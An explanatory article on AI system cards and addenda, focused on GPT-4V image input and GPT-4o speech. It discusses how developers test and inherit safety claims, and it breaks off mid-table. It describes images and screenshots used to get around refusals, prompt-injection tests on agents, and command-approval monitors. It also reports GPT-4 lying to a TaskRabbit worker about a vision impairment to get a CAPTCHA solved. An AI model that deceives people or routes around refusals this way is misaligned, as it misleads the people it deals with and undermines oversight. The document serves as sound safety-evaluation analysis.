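# System card addenda for new modalities and features on released AI models

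## What system cards and addenda are

A system card is a developer's public report on the safety tests it ran on an AI system it has released, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI uses that name for most of its reports. Google DeepMind usually publishes a shorter report on a single model, called a model card. Both companies keep extending models after release. A text model may gain a new modality (a kind of input or output, such as images, speech or video) or start to power a coding agent. The developer then often publishes an addendum, which supplements the existing card instead of replacing it. OpenAI was already writing separate safety reports for new features in September 2023, when it gave GPT-4 the ability to take in images.

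An addendum relies on the system card of its parent model, the released model on which the new feature runs. This avoids repetition, but it also means that some of the evidence behind an addendum is in another document, about a system that did not yet have the feature.

### Models and products

A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. ChatGPT is a product that combines OpenAI's models with software that screens what users send and what the models return, connects the models to tools such as a web browser, and helps staff find abusers. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) makes the same distinction between model and product. The company trains the model to match human preferences, attacks it to find weaknesses, and then adds product-level measures such as monitoring and enforcement. The refusals, filters and monitors that surround a model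 in a product make up its safety stack.

Several products can use the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and runs it in Codex, its coding agent. Later that month it also put Astra into "dots", always-on agents that each have a cloud computer and a browser and follow up on a user's work by email and Slack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both products use the same network, but dots have their own rules about when to stop and ask the user for permission, and a time budget that guides how long they work. A product can also use more than one model. The voice models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) hold the conversation and pass harder work to other OpenAI models, which the company calls delegation.

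A safety result applies to a particular combination of model and safeguards, so it helps to know which combination was tested. For Astra, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests (adversarial prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) on the model with the production safeguards off. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* instead reports tests of the whole system, from prompt to picture. On prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images, the moderation filters blocked 89.1% of attempts, the model made a harmless picture in 10.4%, and the user was shown a forbidden image in 0.52%. Tests of the image model alone would probably have made the product look much less safe than it was, and a product that used the model without the filters would have lost most of the protection.

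### What goes into a card, and what an addendum adds

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* aims to cover the model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations, along with outside assessments of dangerous capabilities. Cards have grown since then, and the Astra card starts with training data before covering harmful requests, teenage users, jailbreaks, health advice, whether the model stays within its instructions, and whether people can monitor its reasoning. It then turns to catastrophic risk and the safeguards against it.

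System cards are no longer as limited to safety measures at launch as Engadget described them in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and by the end of the month its change log had six entries. One corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and others added appendices on two smaller models and on dots.

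An addendum is narrower than a system card. OpenAI says its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the "marginal risks" of image generation, meaning the risks the feature adds to those of the existing system. An addendum can also cover something other than a new modality. OpenAI (2025) links its card for the o3 and o4-mini models to two addenda on agents, one for Codex and one for the web-browsing agent Operator. OpenAI also used an addendum to report updated safety scores for GPT-5.1, a new version of GPT-5, and wrote that the safeguards were largely those in the GPT-5 card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers only a change in behavior, an update to ChatGPT's default model meant to improve its responses to people in distress.

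### The policies behind the verdicts on catastrophic risk

Many cards include a verdict on whether the model could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI reaches its verdict under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must assess any model the policy covers in three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High threshold, and a model that crosses it needs strong safeguards before release. In biology, the threshold is novice uplift, which means the model gives someone with only basic technical training enough help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate attacks from start to finish on reasonably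 well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of serious software flaws. In self-improvement, the model must be worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next threshold, Critical, requires safeguards even during development. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, which it did in cybersecurity. The 2025 version of the framework removed persuasion, which OpenAI used to track.

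The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews launches that fall under the framework. The framework also covers when a change to a released model calls for a new assessment. The group reads the test results and, if a model is High, a report on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members, makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the company's board of directors can reverse a decision. A finding by the group that a model is below High, as reported in a card, is therefore the company's own judgment, reached through a set procedure. The Preparedness Framework was still in force in 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in a separate document on the company's legal duties.

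Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. At these levels, a model without extra safeguards could pose a severe risk. The current version also sets lower Tracked Capability Levels for some of these areas. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release.

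### Safeguards and how developers measure them

The simplest safeguard is for the model to refuse to help. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of requests for severe biological harm, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model trained to refuse may start turning away students and doctors too, so OpenAI also measures how often it answers harmless biology questions. Astra answered 97.8% of them, slightly fewer than its predecessor.

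A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or what comes out. ChatGPT Images 2.5 has several. One language model reads the request before the image generator receives it. Another checks any uploaded picture together with the text, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. Across all the categories of forbidden content OpenAI tested, 1.09% of hostile prompts to the main model still led to a forbidden image being shown.

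Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it gave more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to successive versions of the model over several months. OpenAI has also trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which writes more malicious prompts and emails than any human team could.

A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its precision is the share of the items it flags that are harmful. If 100 of 1,000 images are harmful, and a filter flags 120 images of which 90 are harmful, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. Developers also need to measure false alarms, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall but is useless. OpenAI followed this logic when it tested the program that approves or blocks certain commands from dots. It edited records of real employee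 sessions so that an action was no longer allowed, creating 30 cases for each of six kinds of harm, and measured recall on those. Then it ran the same program on 5,000 unedited employee requests to see how many the program would deny.

Provenance marks are safeguards that help people find out where a picture or recording came from, but don't prevent anyone from making it. OpenAI's help page *C2PA nas imagens do ChatGPT* explains the two kinds the company uses. C2PA is an open metadata standard that stores a record of origin in the image file, much as a camera stores the date of a photograph. SynthID, a Google DeepMind technology, puts an invisible watermark in the picture itself. A screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, but the watermark may survive. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that the company extended SynthID from images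 to audio in July 2026.

### Four things a developer can do with an earlier claim

A system card is, in the end, a collection of claims. The model refuses these requests; the filter catches that share of attacks; the model is below High in cybersecurity. When the developer builds something new on the model and writes a later document about it, it can do one of four things with each claim:

1. Test it again, with the new feature in place.
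2. Inherit it, by referring to the earlier card without running a new test.
3. Argue that the risk cannot arise, usually because the new system lacks some ability.
4. Say nothing about it.

For the appendix on dots, OpenAI tested again for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, because an agent that works through someone's email all day will meet far more such material than a chatbot does. In each of 100 runs, it sent dots 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. The verdicts on biology and cybersecurity are inherited from Astra. For each, OpenAI states that dots run on Astra, gives Astra's rating (High for biology, Critical for cybersecurity) and refers the reader to the main card. The appendix does not cover self-improvement. The main card does assess Astra in that category, so OpenAI may well have meant the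 result to carry over, but it did not say so.

In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI dismisses the risk of self-improvement with an argument instead of a test. It says that image models cannot write and run code in a way that would allow self-improvement.

These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. A new test provides direct evidence about the new system, at least under the conditions the developer tried. An inherited claim also depends on the assumption that the new feature doesn't change the relevant ability or behavior. That assumption is easy to accept for dots and biology, because a model keeps its knowledge of pathogens when it gets a browser, and the inherited rating was already High. It would be harder to accept if the rating had been low and the new feature could raise it. An argument holds only while its premise is true. In the GPT-Live card, OpenAI explains that the voice models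 pose little cybersecurity risk of their own partly because they cannot run code, and promises to reassess the risk before giving them more tools. If a card doesn't address a risk, readers can only guess whether the new feature affects it.

The scheme applies to claims, not whole documents, because developers freely mix the four within a document. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), subtitled "August Updates", covers new versions of two models for ChatGPT. OpenAI retested their dangerous capabilities and rated both High in biology and cybersecurity, as it had the July versions. It applied the safeguards already described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

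### Why the titles are a poor guide

OpenAI does not reserve "system card" for a full round of tests and "addendum" for a partial one. In late November 2026, the front page of its Deployment Safety Hub, *Deployment safety*, listed eight documents. Three were system cards, for GPT-6 Cyber, ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1. Three were addenda, for GPT-Rosalind-6, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. One was an "update" on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and one was a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images. Luna therefore appears in two October documents, the update and an addendum dated October 29. GPT-6.1 Terra has its own name and version number, but its document is an addendum to the Astra card. Images 2.6 has its own system card, although its number is only a small step from 2.5.

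The same document can change its name. OpenAI called its GPT-5.1 report a "system card addendum" in the report itself, but OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published that December, refers to it as the GPT-5.1 System Card. OpenAI's label for its image generation reports also changed. It wrote an addendum when it gave GPT-4o a built-in image generator in March 2025, but by the following spring it had moved to a full title with OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), where it wrote that the core safeguards rested on the same foundations as those of the previous version.

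A document titled "System Card" does not necessarily involve more testing than one titled "Updates". OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests for the GPT-Live *System Card* because the voice models had scored below an existing text model on several measures of general ability. For the GPT-5.6 *August Updates*, it tested both models on four laboratory troubleshooting tests, and each model exceeded the warning level on three of them.

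## Image input for GPT-4 (2023)

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, dated September 25, 2023, is titled as a full report but works as an addendum to the long GPT-4 card OpenAI had published that March. GPT-4V, or GPT-4 with vision, accepts pictures along with text and answers in text. The card mostly covers what changes when the model accepts pictures.

OpenAI trained GPT-4V the same way as GPT-4, on text and images together, rather than adding vision to a finished text model. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, training finished in August 2022. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a model that could take in images, but most people could use it only with text. The March card also covered only text and described image capabilities as "explicitly out of scope".

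Some people got image input well before OpenAI published its safety report in September. A pilot with blind users began in March. In July, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, began rolling out GPT-4 image input to the public in Bing Chat, according to its *Furthering our AI ambitions* (2023).

OpenAI announced its own launch in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), published the same day as the card. The company promised paying users image input within two weeks and said that GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 with image input would power the feature. The card covers only GPT-4V and contains no safety claims about GPT-3.5.

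### Early users

The pilot was with Be My Eyes, a Danish startup whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. In March 2023 Be My Eyes (2023) opened a waitlist for an assistant that would use GPT-4 to describe photos users took with their phones. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

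The assistant made confident mistakes. It told one tester about a menu item that wasn't there. It described nonexistent buttons on a remote control to Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. OpenAI wrote that errors became rarer and less severe during the pilot, but gave no error rates. Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the assistant to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street.

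Faces caused the most disagreement. OpenAI began obscuring them during the pilot for privacy reasons, and testers objected that a sighted person gets this information just by looking. A week before the card came out, Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) distinguished describing people from identifying them, saying that users wanted to know what people looked like and that the company wasn't asking for the model to name them. OpenAI accepted the distinction and wrote in the card that it was designing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone.

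OpenAI also ran a three-month alpha, an early trial for developers, with more than a thousand testers. It analyzed samples of their traffic from July and August to learn how people used the model to identify someone, get medical advice or break CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. About 20% of the sampled prompts were general requests to explain or describe a picture. Looking more closely, OpenAI found questions about diagnoses, treatments and medication. It used the findings to refine its tests and safeguards, but didn't publish how common each kind of risky request was.

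### What OpenAI tested again

OpenAI ran two main kinds of automated test. Refusal tests measured how often the model declined risky requests, and accuracy tests measured how often it picked the right answer from five options. Outside red teamers also tested the model by hand in areas such as science, medicine and hateful content.

Much of the work was about pictures of people. OpenAI tested whether the model would name someone in a photograph, using public collections of celebrity faces, pictures of members of Congress and, for people who aren't famous, pictures of its own employees. In July, Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, told the press that the model could recognize the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other staff, Deccan Herald reported. OpenAI steered the model to refuse more than 98% of identification requests and reported its remaining accuracy as 0%.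 Guessing among five options would give about 20%, so the zero probably comes from refusals and doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to recognize faces.

An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that the picture and the user's text can't support, such as what job a woman has or which of two people is more dangerous. Early versions of GPT-4V readily drew such conclusions. When a red teamer asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model talked about her weight. OpenAI collected such prompts from its red teamers and trained the model to refuse them. The model then refused every prompt in an internal test. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped to relax it later for low-risk questions.

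OpenAI wanted to catch requests for illicit advice in which the words and the picture are harmless separately but harmful together, so it added images to text prompts it already had. It used GPT-4 to find the two most harmful short phrases in each prompt, then replaced each phrase with an image from the web. A picture of a knife, for example, might replace the word "kill". People then removed the substitutions that had changed the prompt's meaning. After training on such prompts, the model refused in 97.2% of its answers to requests for illicit advice.

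OpenAI also used picture substitution to convert its older tests on self-harm, erotic and violent content. This was an easy way to reuse tests with known right answers, and it directly checked whether users could get around the old refusals with pictures. But a model trained on one kind of disguise will probably do better against that disguise than against a new one.

These refusal rates are hard to interpret without the number of prompts behind them, which OpenAI didn't publish. It also didn't report how often the model refused harmless questions about pictures of people, although it admitted that the model's refusals in this area were "fairly broad but imperfect". A separate measure, "correct refusal style", counted only concise refusals as correct. That rate rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. The 50% doesn't contradict the 100% refusal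 rate, because it measures how the model refused.

Users had already found many text prompts that got around ChatGPT's refusals, and with image input they could put the same words in a picture, where a text filter wouldn't detect them. OpenAI turned a large set of known jailbreaks into screenshots to test this. It also added a tool that extracts text from images and sends it to the moderation system. On screenshots of prompts that the model should refuse, the model and the added safeguards together reached OpenAI's target of 100%, whereas the 97.2% for illicit advice is a result for the trained model alone.

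OpenAI used public datasets to measure the model's ability to solve CAPTCHAs and to geolocate photographs (work out where they were taken), but published no scores. It wrote only that the model usually couldn't place a picture more precisely than the city. There was some outside evidence on CAPTCHAs, because Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist, had already used the tool to decode one. It named both obscured words, and its reply included a statement that such puzzles exist to keep out bots like itself.

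Red teamers with medical training tested GPT-4V's medical advice by asking questions both as patients and as professionals. The model sometimes read a scan correctly, then gave a wrong answer when asked the same question again. It could also confuse left and right, because by convention a scan shows the patient facing the viewer. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was not fit for any medical function. Alpha users were already asking it about diagnoses, but the card has no figure for how often the model gave medical advice.

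### What OpenAI carried over from GPT-4

Under the heading "transfer benefits", OpenAI listed protections from earlier products that it expected to keep working. GPT-4V would still refuse forbidden text requests. OpenAI's filters for abusive text in prompts and answers would still support monitoring and enforcement. OpenAI would also detect explicit image uploads much as it already did for DALL·E, its image generator.

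OpenAI gave one sentence of evidence for the refusals, with no numbers. It reported that in internal evaluations GPT-4V was as good at refusing text requests as its "base language model", presumably GPT-4 without images. Even if that is right, it shows only that the version with vision was no worse at refusing text requests. It doesn't show that the model would refuse the same request if a picture replaced part of it. OpenAI evidently didn't assume it would, since it trained and tested the model on prompts with pictures.

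GPT-4V still produced only text, so a text filter that could detect a dangerous answer from GPT-4 could detect the same answer from GPT-4V. But the old filters couldn't check the contents of an image. The text-reading tool closed part of that gap, but it didn't help with images without words, such as a photograph of a knife. For such prompts, the main defense was the model's refusal. The old filters also served "post-hoc enforcement", meaning they helped OpenAI act against abusive users afterwards but didn't necessarily stop an answer from reaching them.

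OpenAI wrote that these carried-over protections let it concentrate on new risks: harmless words and pictures that become harmful in combination, images of people, and pictures containing hostile text. Relying on the inherited claim was sensible because the new tests covered the cases where the old protections were most likely to fail.

### Footnote 2

For catastrophic risks, OpenAI relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-4. The second footnote lists the areas it had explored: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, weapons development, interaction with other systems, and self-replication. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4V "inherits the assessment in those areas" and that they had not been a key focus because "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". It cited no test to support this reason.

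The assessment carried over from GPT-4 to GPT-4V described what expert testers had seen but gave no risk rating. OpenAI had no Preparedness Framework yet, and formed its preparedness team only in October 2023, as The Edge Singapore reported. More than 50 experts tested GPT-4 across many kinds of risk. Those who worked on weapons asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions, and found that GPT-4 saved time, in some cases several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to build a weapon, but that its information would help people without scientific training the most. GPT-4's answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, especially when testers asked for instructions with several steps.

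Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the testers, told Gaulkin (2023) in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* that she spent about 10 hours on the model, mostly on a version without the safety training. She wasn't alarmed by it, and thought the exercise was worthwhile but exploratory. OpenAI also thanked her as a GPT-4V tester but didn't specify what she tested.

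The conclusion about self-replication that carried over from GPT-4 to GPT-4V was even more tentative. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studied whether models could act dangerously on their own, tested early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. It never had the final version and couldn't fine-tune the model. OpenAI wrote that the center would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4 as launched.

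OpenAI had a good case for the footnote at the time but didn't make it there. GPT-4V had the same training process as GPT-4, so there was little reason to expect new knowledge of pathogens or chemicals. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also compares exam results with and without vision. On Advanced Placement exams, taken by US high school students, GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5 in biology and 4 in chemistry either way. It also got 87 of 150 points in a biology olympiad semifinal either way, and in a chemistry olympiad it got 36 of 60 points with vision and 38 without. Vision did help on some other exams, raising the score on the quantitative part of the test for US graduate schools from 157 to 163. These exams don't test whether a photograph of an experiment would help someone carry it out, but they are the best contemporary evidence that vision had not made the model much stronger in the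 relevant sciences.

The red teamers' findings on scientific images also partly support the footnote. GPT-4V sometimes merged two neighboring labels in a diagram into a term that doesn't exist. It missed mathematical symbols, misread colors and positions, and misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. Its information on making a dangerous synthetic opioid could be inaccurate, and OpenAI judged that such errors limited its use for these tasks. An attacker would also still need materials and laboratory equipment, which image input does not provide.

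But the same red teamers found that GPT-4V could extract complex information from specialized images in scientific papers, which a text-only model can't do, and could in some cases understand advanced recent research. In March, OpenAI had identified GPT-4's ability to find obscure public information and make it understandable to non-experts as a key driver of risk. Image input gives the model more such information to work with, and lets a novice who doesn't know the right words for a problem show it a picture instead. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4V's "imperfect but increased proficiency" could make it appear useful for some dangerous tasks.

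Testers could have found out by trying the same weapons-related tasks with and without pictures, much as they had compared GPT-4 with search engines. The March work had also shown that additions to a model can matter. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, told the Financial Times (*OpenAI's red team*, 2023) that GPT-4 had proposed a possible chemical weapon at his request, and that he had used plug-ins to give the model scientific papers.

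The footnote's conclusion about chemical and biological weapons was probably right in 2023, because GPT-4 was too unreliable for images to make a large difference. But that reason applies only to a weak model, while the footnote's wording covers image input in general. Developers later added images to their biology tests, and Anthropic's *System card* (2025) includes a virology test with images.

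The footnote is least convincing on self-replication and interaction with other systems. In the Alignment Research Center's best-known example, GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it, claiming to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. A model with vision might not need the worker. In the main text of the GPT-4V card, OpenAI lists CAPTCHA breaking as a concern because it lets AI systems use services intended for people. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that image input doesn't meaningfully alter capabilities in these areas. Earlier versions did so badly on the rest of the task that the change may well have been too small to make GPT-4V dangerous, but OpenAI could have made that argument instead.

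OpenAI did test another visual system for weapons risks. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published eight days later, describes how red teamers tried to get diagrams and visual instructions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the new image generator. OpenAI explained that the risks differ from those of text-only models, and the testers found minimal risk, partly because the pictures were inaccurate. There was a reason to treat the two systems differently, because DALL·E 3 was a new model with a new kind of output, while GPT-4V shared its training with a model that experts had already examined. Even so, a short round of red teaming was clearly feasible for GPT-4V and would have provided some direct evidence for the footnote. For self-replication and tool use, OpenAI again relied on argument, writing that DALL·E 3 did not "meaningfully alter the risk landscape".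 When it assessed GPT-4o the following year, OpenAI included vision in most of its tests for catastrophic risk.

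## Speech in GPT-4o (2024)

OpenAI released GPT-4o in stages. The model can take in text, images, audio and video, and produce text, audio and images. At launch on May 13, 2024, it accepted text and images but produced only text. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) said that audio presented "a variety of novel risks" and needed more safety work first. Axios (2024) reported that a small number of paying ChatGPT users got the new speech feature, Advanced Voice Mode, on July 30, and that OpenAI hoped to offer it to all subscribers by the fall. The system card came out on August 8, almost three months after the text launch and nine days after the voice trial began. An outage notice, OpenAI's *Advanced Voice inaccessible to some alpha users* (2024), shows that speech was still in alpha in mid-September.

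Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT talked using three models in a row. One turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a third model read the answer aloud. With GPT-4 this took 5.4 seconds on average. The language model got no information about the speaker's tone or background noise and couldn't laugh or sing. This limited users but kept safety simple, because the language model still took in and produced only text.

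GPT-4o answers speech in about a third of a second and processes sound directly, in the same network as text and images. It can therefore respond to how someone sounds and make sounds that a transcript wouldn't capture. Tests of a text model don't cover either ability.

### A full card for one new modality

The August document is a full system card, but most of its new safety work concerns speech. OpenAI lists six main risks, all related to audio, with their safeguards. It covers text and vision mostly in a footnote, where it says it found no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards.

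GPT-4o had no earlier system card, so OpenAI couldn't have written an addendum. At the May launch, the company had published only a few paragraphs on safety and a scorecard for catastrophic risk, and had promised a later card covering all the modalities. The August card was therefore also the first detailed account of the catastrophic-risk tests on the text model, which people had been using since May. Readers can easily mistake these tests for tests of the voice feature.

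OpenAI's testers squeezed the catastrophic-risk tests for the May launch into a single week to meet the launch date, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. A member of the team responsible told the Post that a week was enough but "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners and pointed out that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Speech got more time. Outside red teamers worked on the model from early March to late June, and the voice trial began a month later.

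### Reading the old tests aloud

OpenAI already had many text prompts for measuring what a model knows and what it refuses to do. It reused them for speech in four steps:

1. Take a prompt from an existing text test, such as a request that the model should refuse.
2. Have a speech generator, usually OpenAI's own Voice Engine, read the prompt aloud.
3. Play the recording to GPT-4o, which answers in speech.
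4. Score the words of the answer and ignore how they sound.

This method reuses tests with known correct answers, as did the picture substitution OpenAI had used for GPT-4V. It also lets the developer compare how the model behaves when given the same request in two modalities. OpenAI described three limitations.

The speech generator can garble the question. Equations and computer code are hard to read aloud, and OpenAI's example of a bad recording is an algebra question full of symbols. A question about how much more light a telescope gathers than an eye worked well. OpenAI left out or rewrote unsuitable tasks because it thought people were unlikely to dictate them to a voice assistant. A wrong answer could still be the fault of either the model or the recording.

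Generated speech may also differ from how people talk to their phones. OpenAI tested the effect of accent using 27 English voices from speakers in many countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly worse with these voices than with OpenAI's own preset voices, but the difference wasn't significant. Its refusals didn't vary with the voice either. However, Voice Engine had generated these recordings too, from samples of the speakers' voices, and all were in English. OpenAI acknowledged that its method might miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over each other.

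Finally, a transcript records only the words, so GPT-4o could give a harmless answer in the wrong person's voice, or add a sound effect, and still get a perfect score. OpenAI therefore needed a separate test for the voice itself.

### Four phases of red teaming

Red teamers from 29 countries looked for problems that OpenAI hadn't thought to measure. They worked in four phases, each with a more complete version of the model.

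| Phase | Red teamers | Input | Output | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges with early versions |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges and conversations, with early safeguards |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Conversations, with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Live conversations in the iPhone app, with near-final versions |

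Only the last group of red teamers used the product as customers would, while the others worked through an internal tool. Testing speech in live conversation matters because people interrupt, cough and use their phones in noisy places, and prepared recordings contain little of this. When OpenAI published the card, red teaming of the version for outside developers was still under way.

OpenAI turned some of the red teamers' findings into quantitative tests. For example, their recordings in several languages showed that a program that checked the model's voice worked better in some languages than in others. Red teamers in phase 3 had a version that could generate images, but OpenAI left that feature for an addendum in March 2025, for which it ran no further catastrophic-risk tests (OpenAI, 2025).

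### Imitating and identifying voices

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to speak in the user's voice without being asked. In one recording that OpenAI published, the model shouts "No!" and continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some of these incidents to very short, often inaudible messages that users sent from noisy places. A model that can copy a voice from a short clip could also help people commit fraud if they could choose whom it imitates.

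OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices, which the company had made with actors. It also built a classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset as the model speaks, and cuts off the output if they don't match. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in English and roughly 20 other widely spoken languages. Its precision was 96% in English and 95% in the other languages, so 4% to 5% of its alarms were false. OpenAI wrote that the classifier might end non-English conversations unnecessarily.

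False alarms could make up a much larger share of the classifier's alerts in real use than in testing. OpenAI didn't publish the mix of conversations in its test, but suppose it used 1,000 with a wrong voice and 1,000 normal ones. Catching all the wrong voices with 96% precision would mean about 42 false alarms. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 42 false alarms for each correct one. The 100% recall matters more for preventing impersonation, but it is harder to judge without the number of recordings.

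OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify people by the sound of their voice. The model should still identify the source of a famous quotation, such as Abraham Lincoln when anyone reads out "four score and seven years ago", but it should refuse to name a celebrity who speaks an ordinary sentence. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to permitted questions rose from 70% to 83%.

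Like GPT-4V, GPT-4o should refuse to make ungrounded inferences, such as how intelligent a speaker is. It should cautiously answer questions about other sensitive traits that are audible, such as an accent. It responded correctly in 60% of cases at first and in 84% after training. OpenAI combined the two kinds of question into one score, so the remaining 16% could be offensive guesses about intelligence or needless refusals to discuss an accent.

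OpenAI's examples of either kind of trait don't include emotions, even though the company advertised a voice mode that "senses and responds to your emotions" (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode*, 2024). Red teamers looked at how the model perceives emotions, but the card gives no score for this. OpenAI also didn't measure whether people become attached to a model with a human-sounding voice. It had noticed early testers saying things like "This is our last day together" to the model, and promised to study emotional reliance further.

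### Refusals in text and in speech

OpenAI had said that GPT-4V benefited from GPT-4's existing refusals of forbidden text requests. For GPT-4o, it measured whether refusals carried over from text to speech by giving the model the same requests in writing and in generated speech. It published two sets of results, both dated August 8.

| Result | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe answer, web version | 99% | 100% |
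| No needless refusal, web version | 89% | 91% |
| No unsafe answer, main text of PDF | 95% | 93% |
| No needless refusal, main text of PDF | 81% | 82% |

The PDF's appendix contains the web version's figures, which contradict those elsewhere in the PDF, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The two documents also give different task counts for an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests whether models can act autonomously. The count is 86 in the PDF and 77 in the web version.

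Speech and text are within two percentage points of each other in both the PDF's table and the web table, so both support the finding that refusals carry over. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, and a gap that small may well be chance. The tables differ on how safe the voice mode was. GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer to about 7% of the spoken test requests according to the PDF, and to almost none according to the web version.

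The appendix breaks down the results by type of request. On sexual content involving minors, the new model avoided unsafe answers 98% of the time in both text and speech, compared with 95% for the text model then in ChatGPT. On nonviolent crime, the new model's rates were 97% in text and 100% in speech. It did no worse in speech than in text in any of the six severe categories.

This is much better evidence than just claiming that old refusals will continue to work, but it applies only to clear recordings. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that the model behaved less safely when the audio was poor, noisy or echoing, or when someone interrupted its answer. It published no measurements of the effect and described its countermeasures as new or still in development. Prompts written for a text test also contain no attacks that depend on tone, such as a desperate plea. Adding street noise and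 interruptions to the existing recordings would have been an easy next step.

As a second safeguard, OpenAI transcribed what the user and the model said, ran its text filter on both transcripts, and blocked speech in certain severe categories. It also blocked the answer if the user's request contained erotic or violent language. As with GPT-4V, the reused filter probably worked well for dangerous instructions, because their content is in the words. OpenAI hadn't designed the measures against erotic and violent speech to catch sounds such as moans, screams or gunshots, although it had some evidence that the model usually refused to make sound effects.

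### Which catastrophic-risk tests used speech

In 2024 the Preparedness Framework had four categories, each rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it was at Medium or below after safeguards. GPT-4o got a borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three, the same ratings as on the May 8 scorecard.

OpenAI used speech in only one category.

| Category | Main tests and results | Speech tested? | Rating |
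|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking contests; solved 19% at high-school level, 0% at college level and 1% at professional level | No | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions with the internet or GPT-4o; the model also answered troubleshooting questions | No | Low |
| Persuasion | Political articles, text chats, audio clips and spoken conversations | Yes | Medium for text, Low for speech |
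| Model autonomy | Setting up models and copying itself, with no complete success in 100 trials; machine learning tasks | No | Low |

It is less clear how much the other tests involved images. A footnote says most of the catastrophic-risk tests focused on "text and vision capabilities", but the main text calls them tests of text capabilities. OpenAI doesn't mention images when describing any individual test, and it ran the autonomy tests in a text-only environment. METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models could deceive their overseers, assessed the model after its text version launched and didn't focus on audio either.

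More than 3,800 people took part in the persuasion study, all from US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Some listened to a political audio clip and others had a spoken conversation, either with GPT-4o or with a human. OpenAI then measured how much their party preference in a hypothetical election had shifted, and asked again a week later. Afterward, it played participants clips supporting the other side.

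| Effect on opinion | GPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, immediately | 5.74% | 8.85% |
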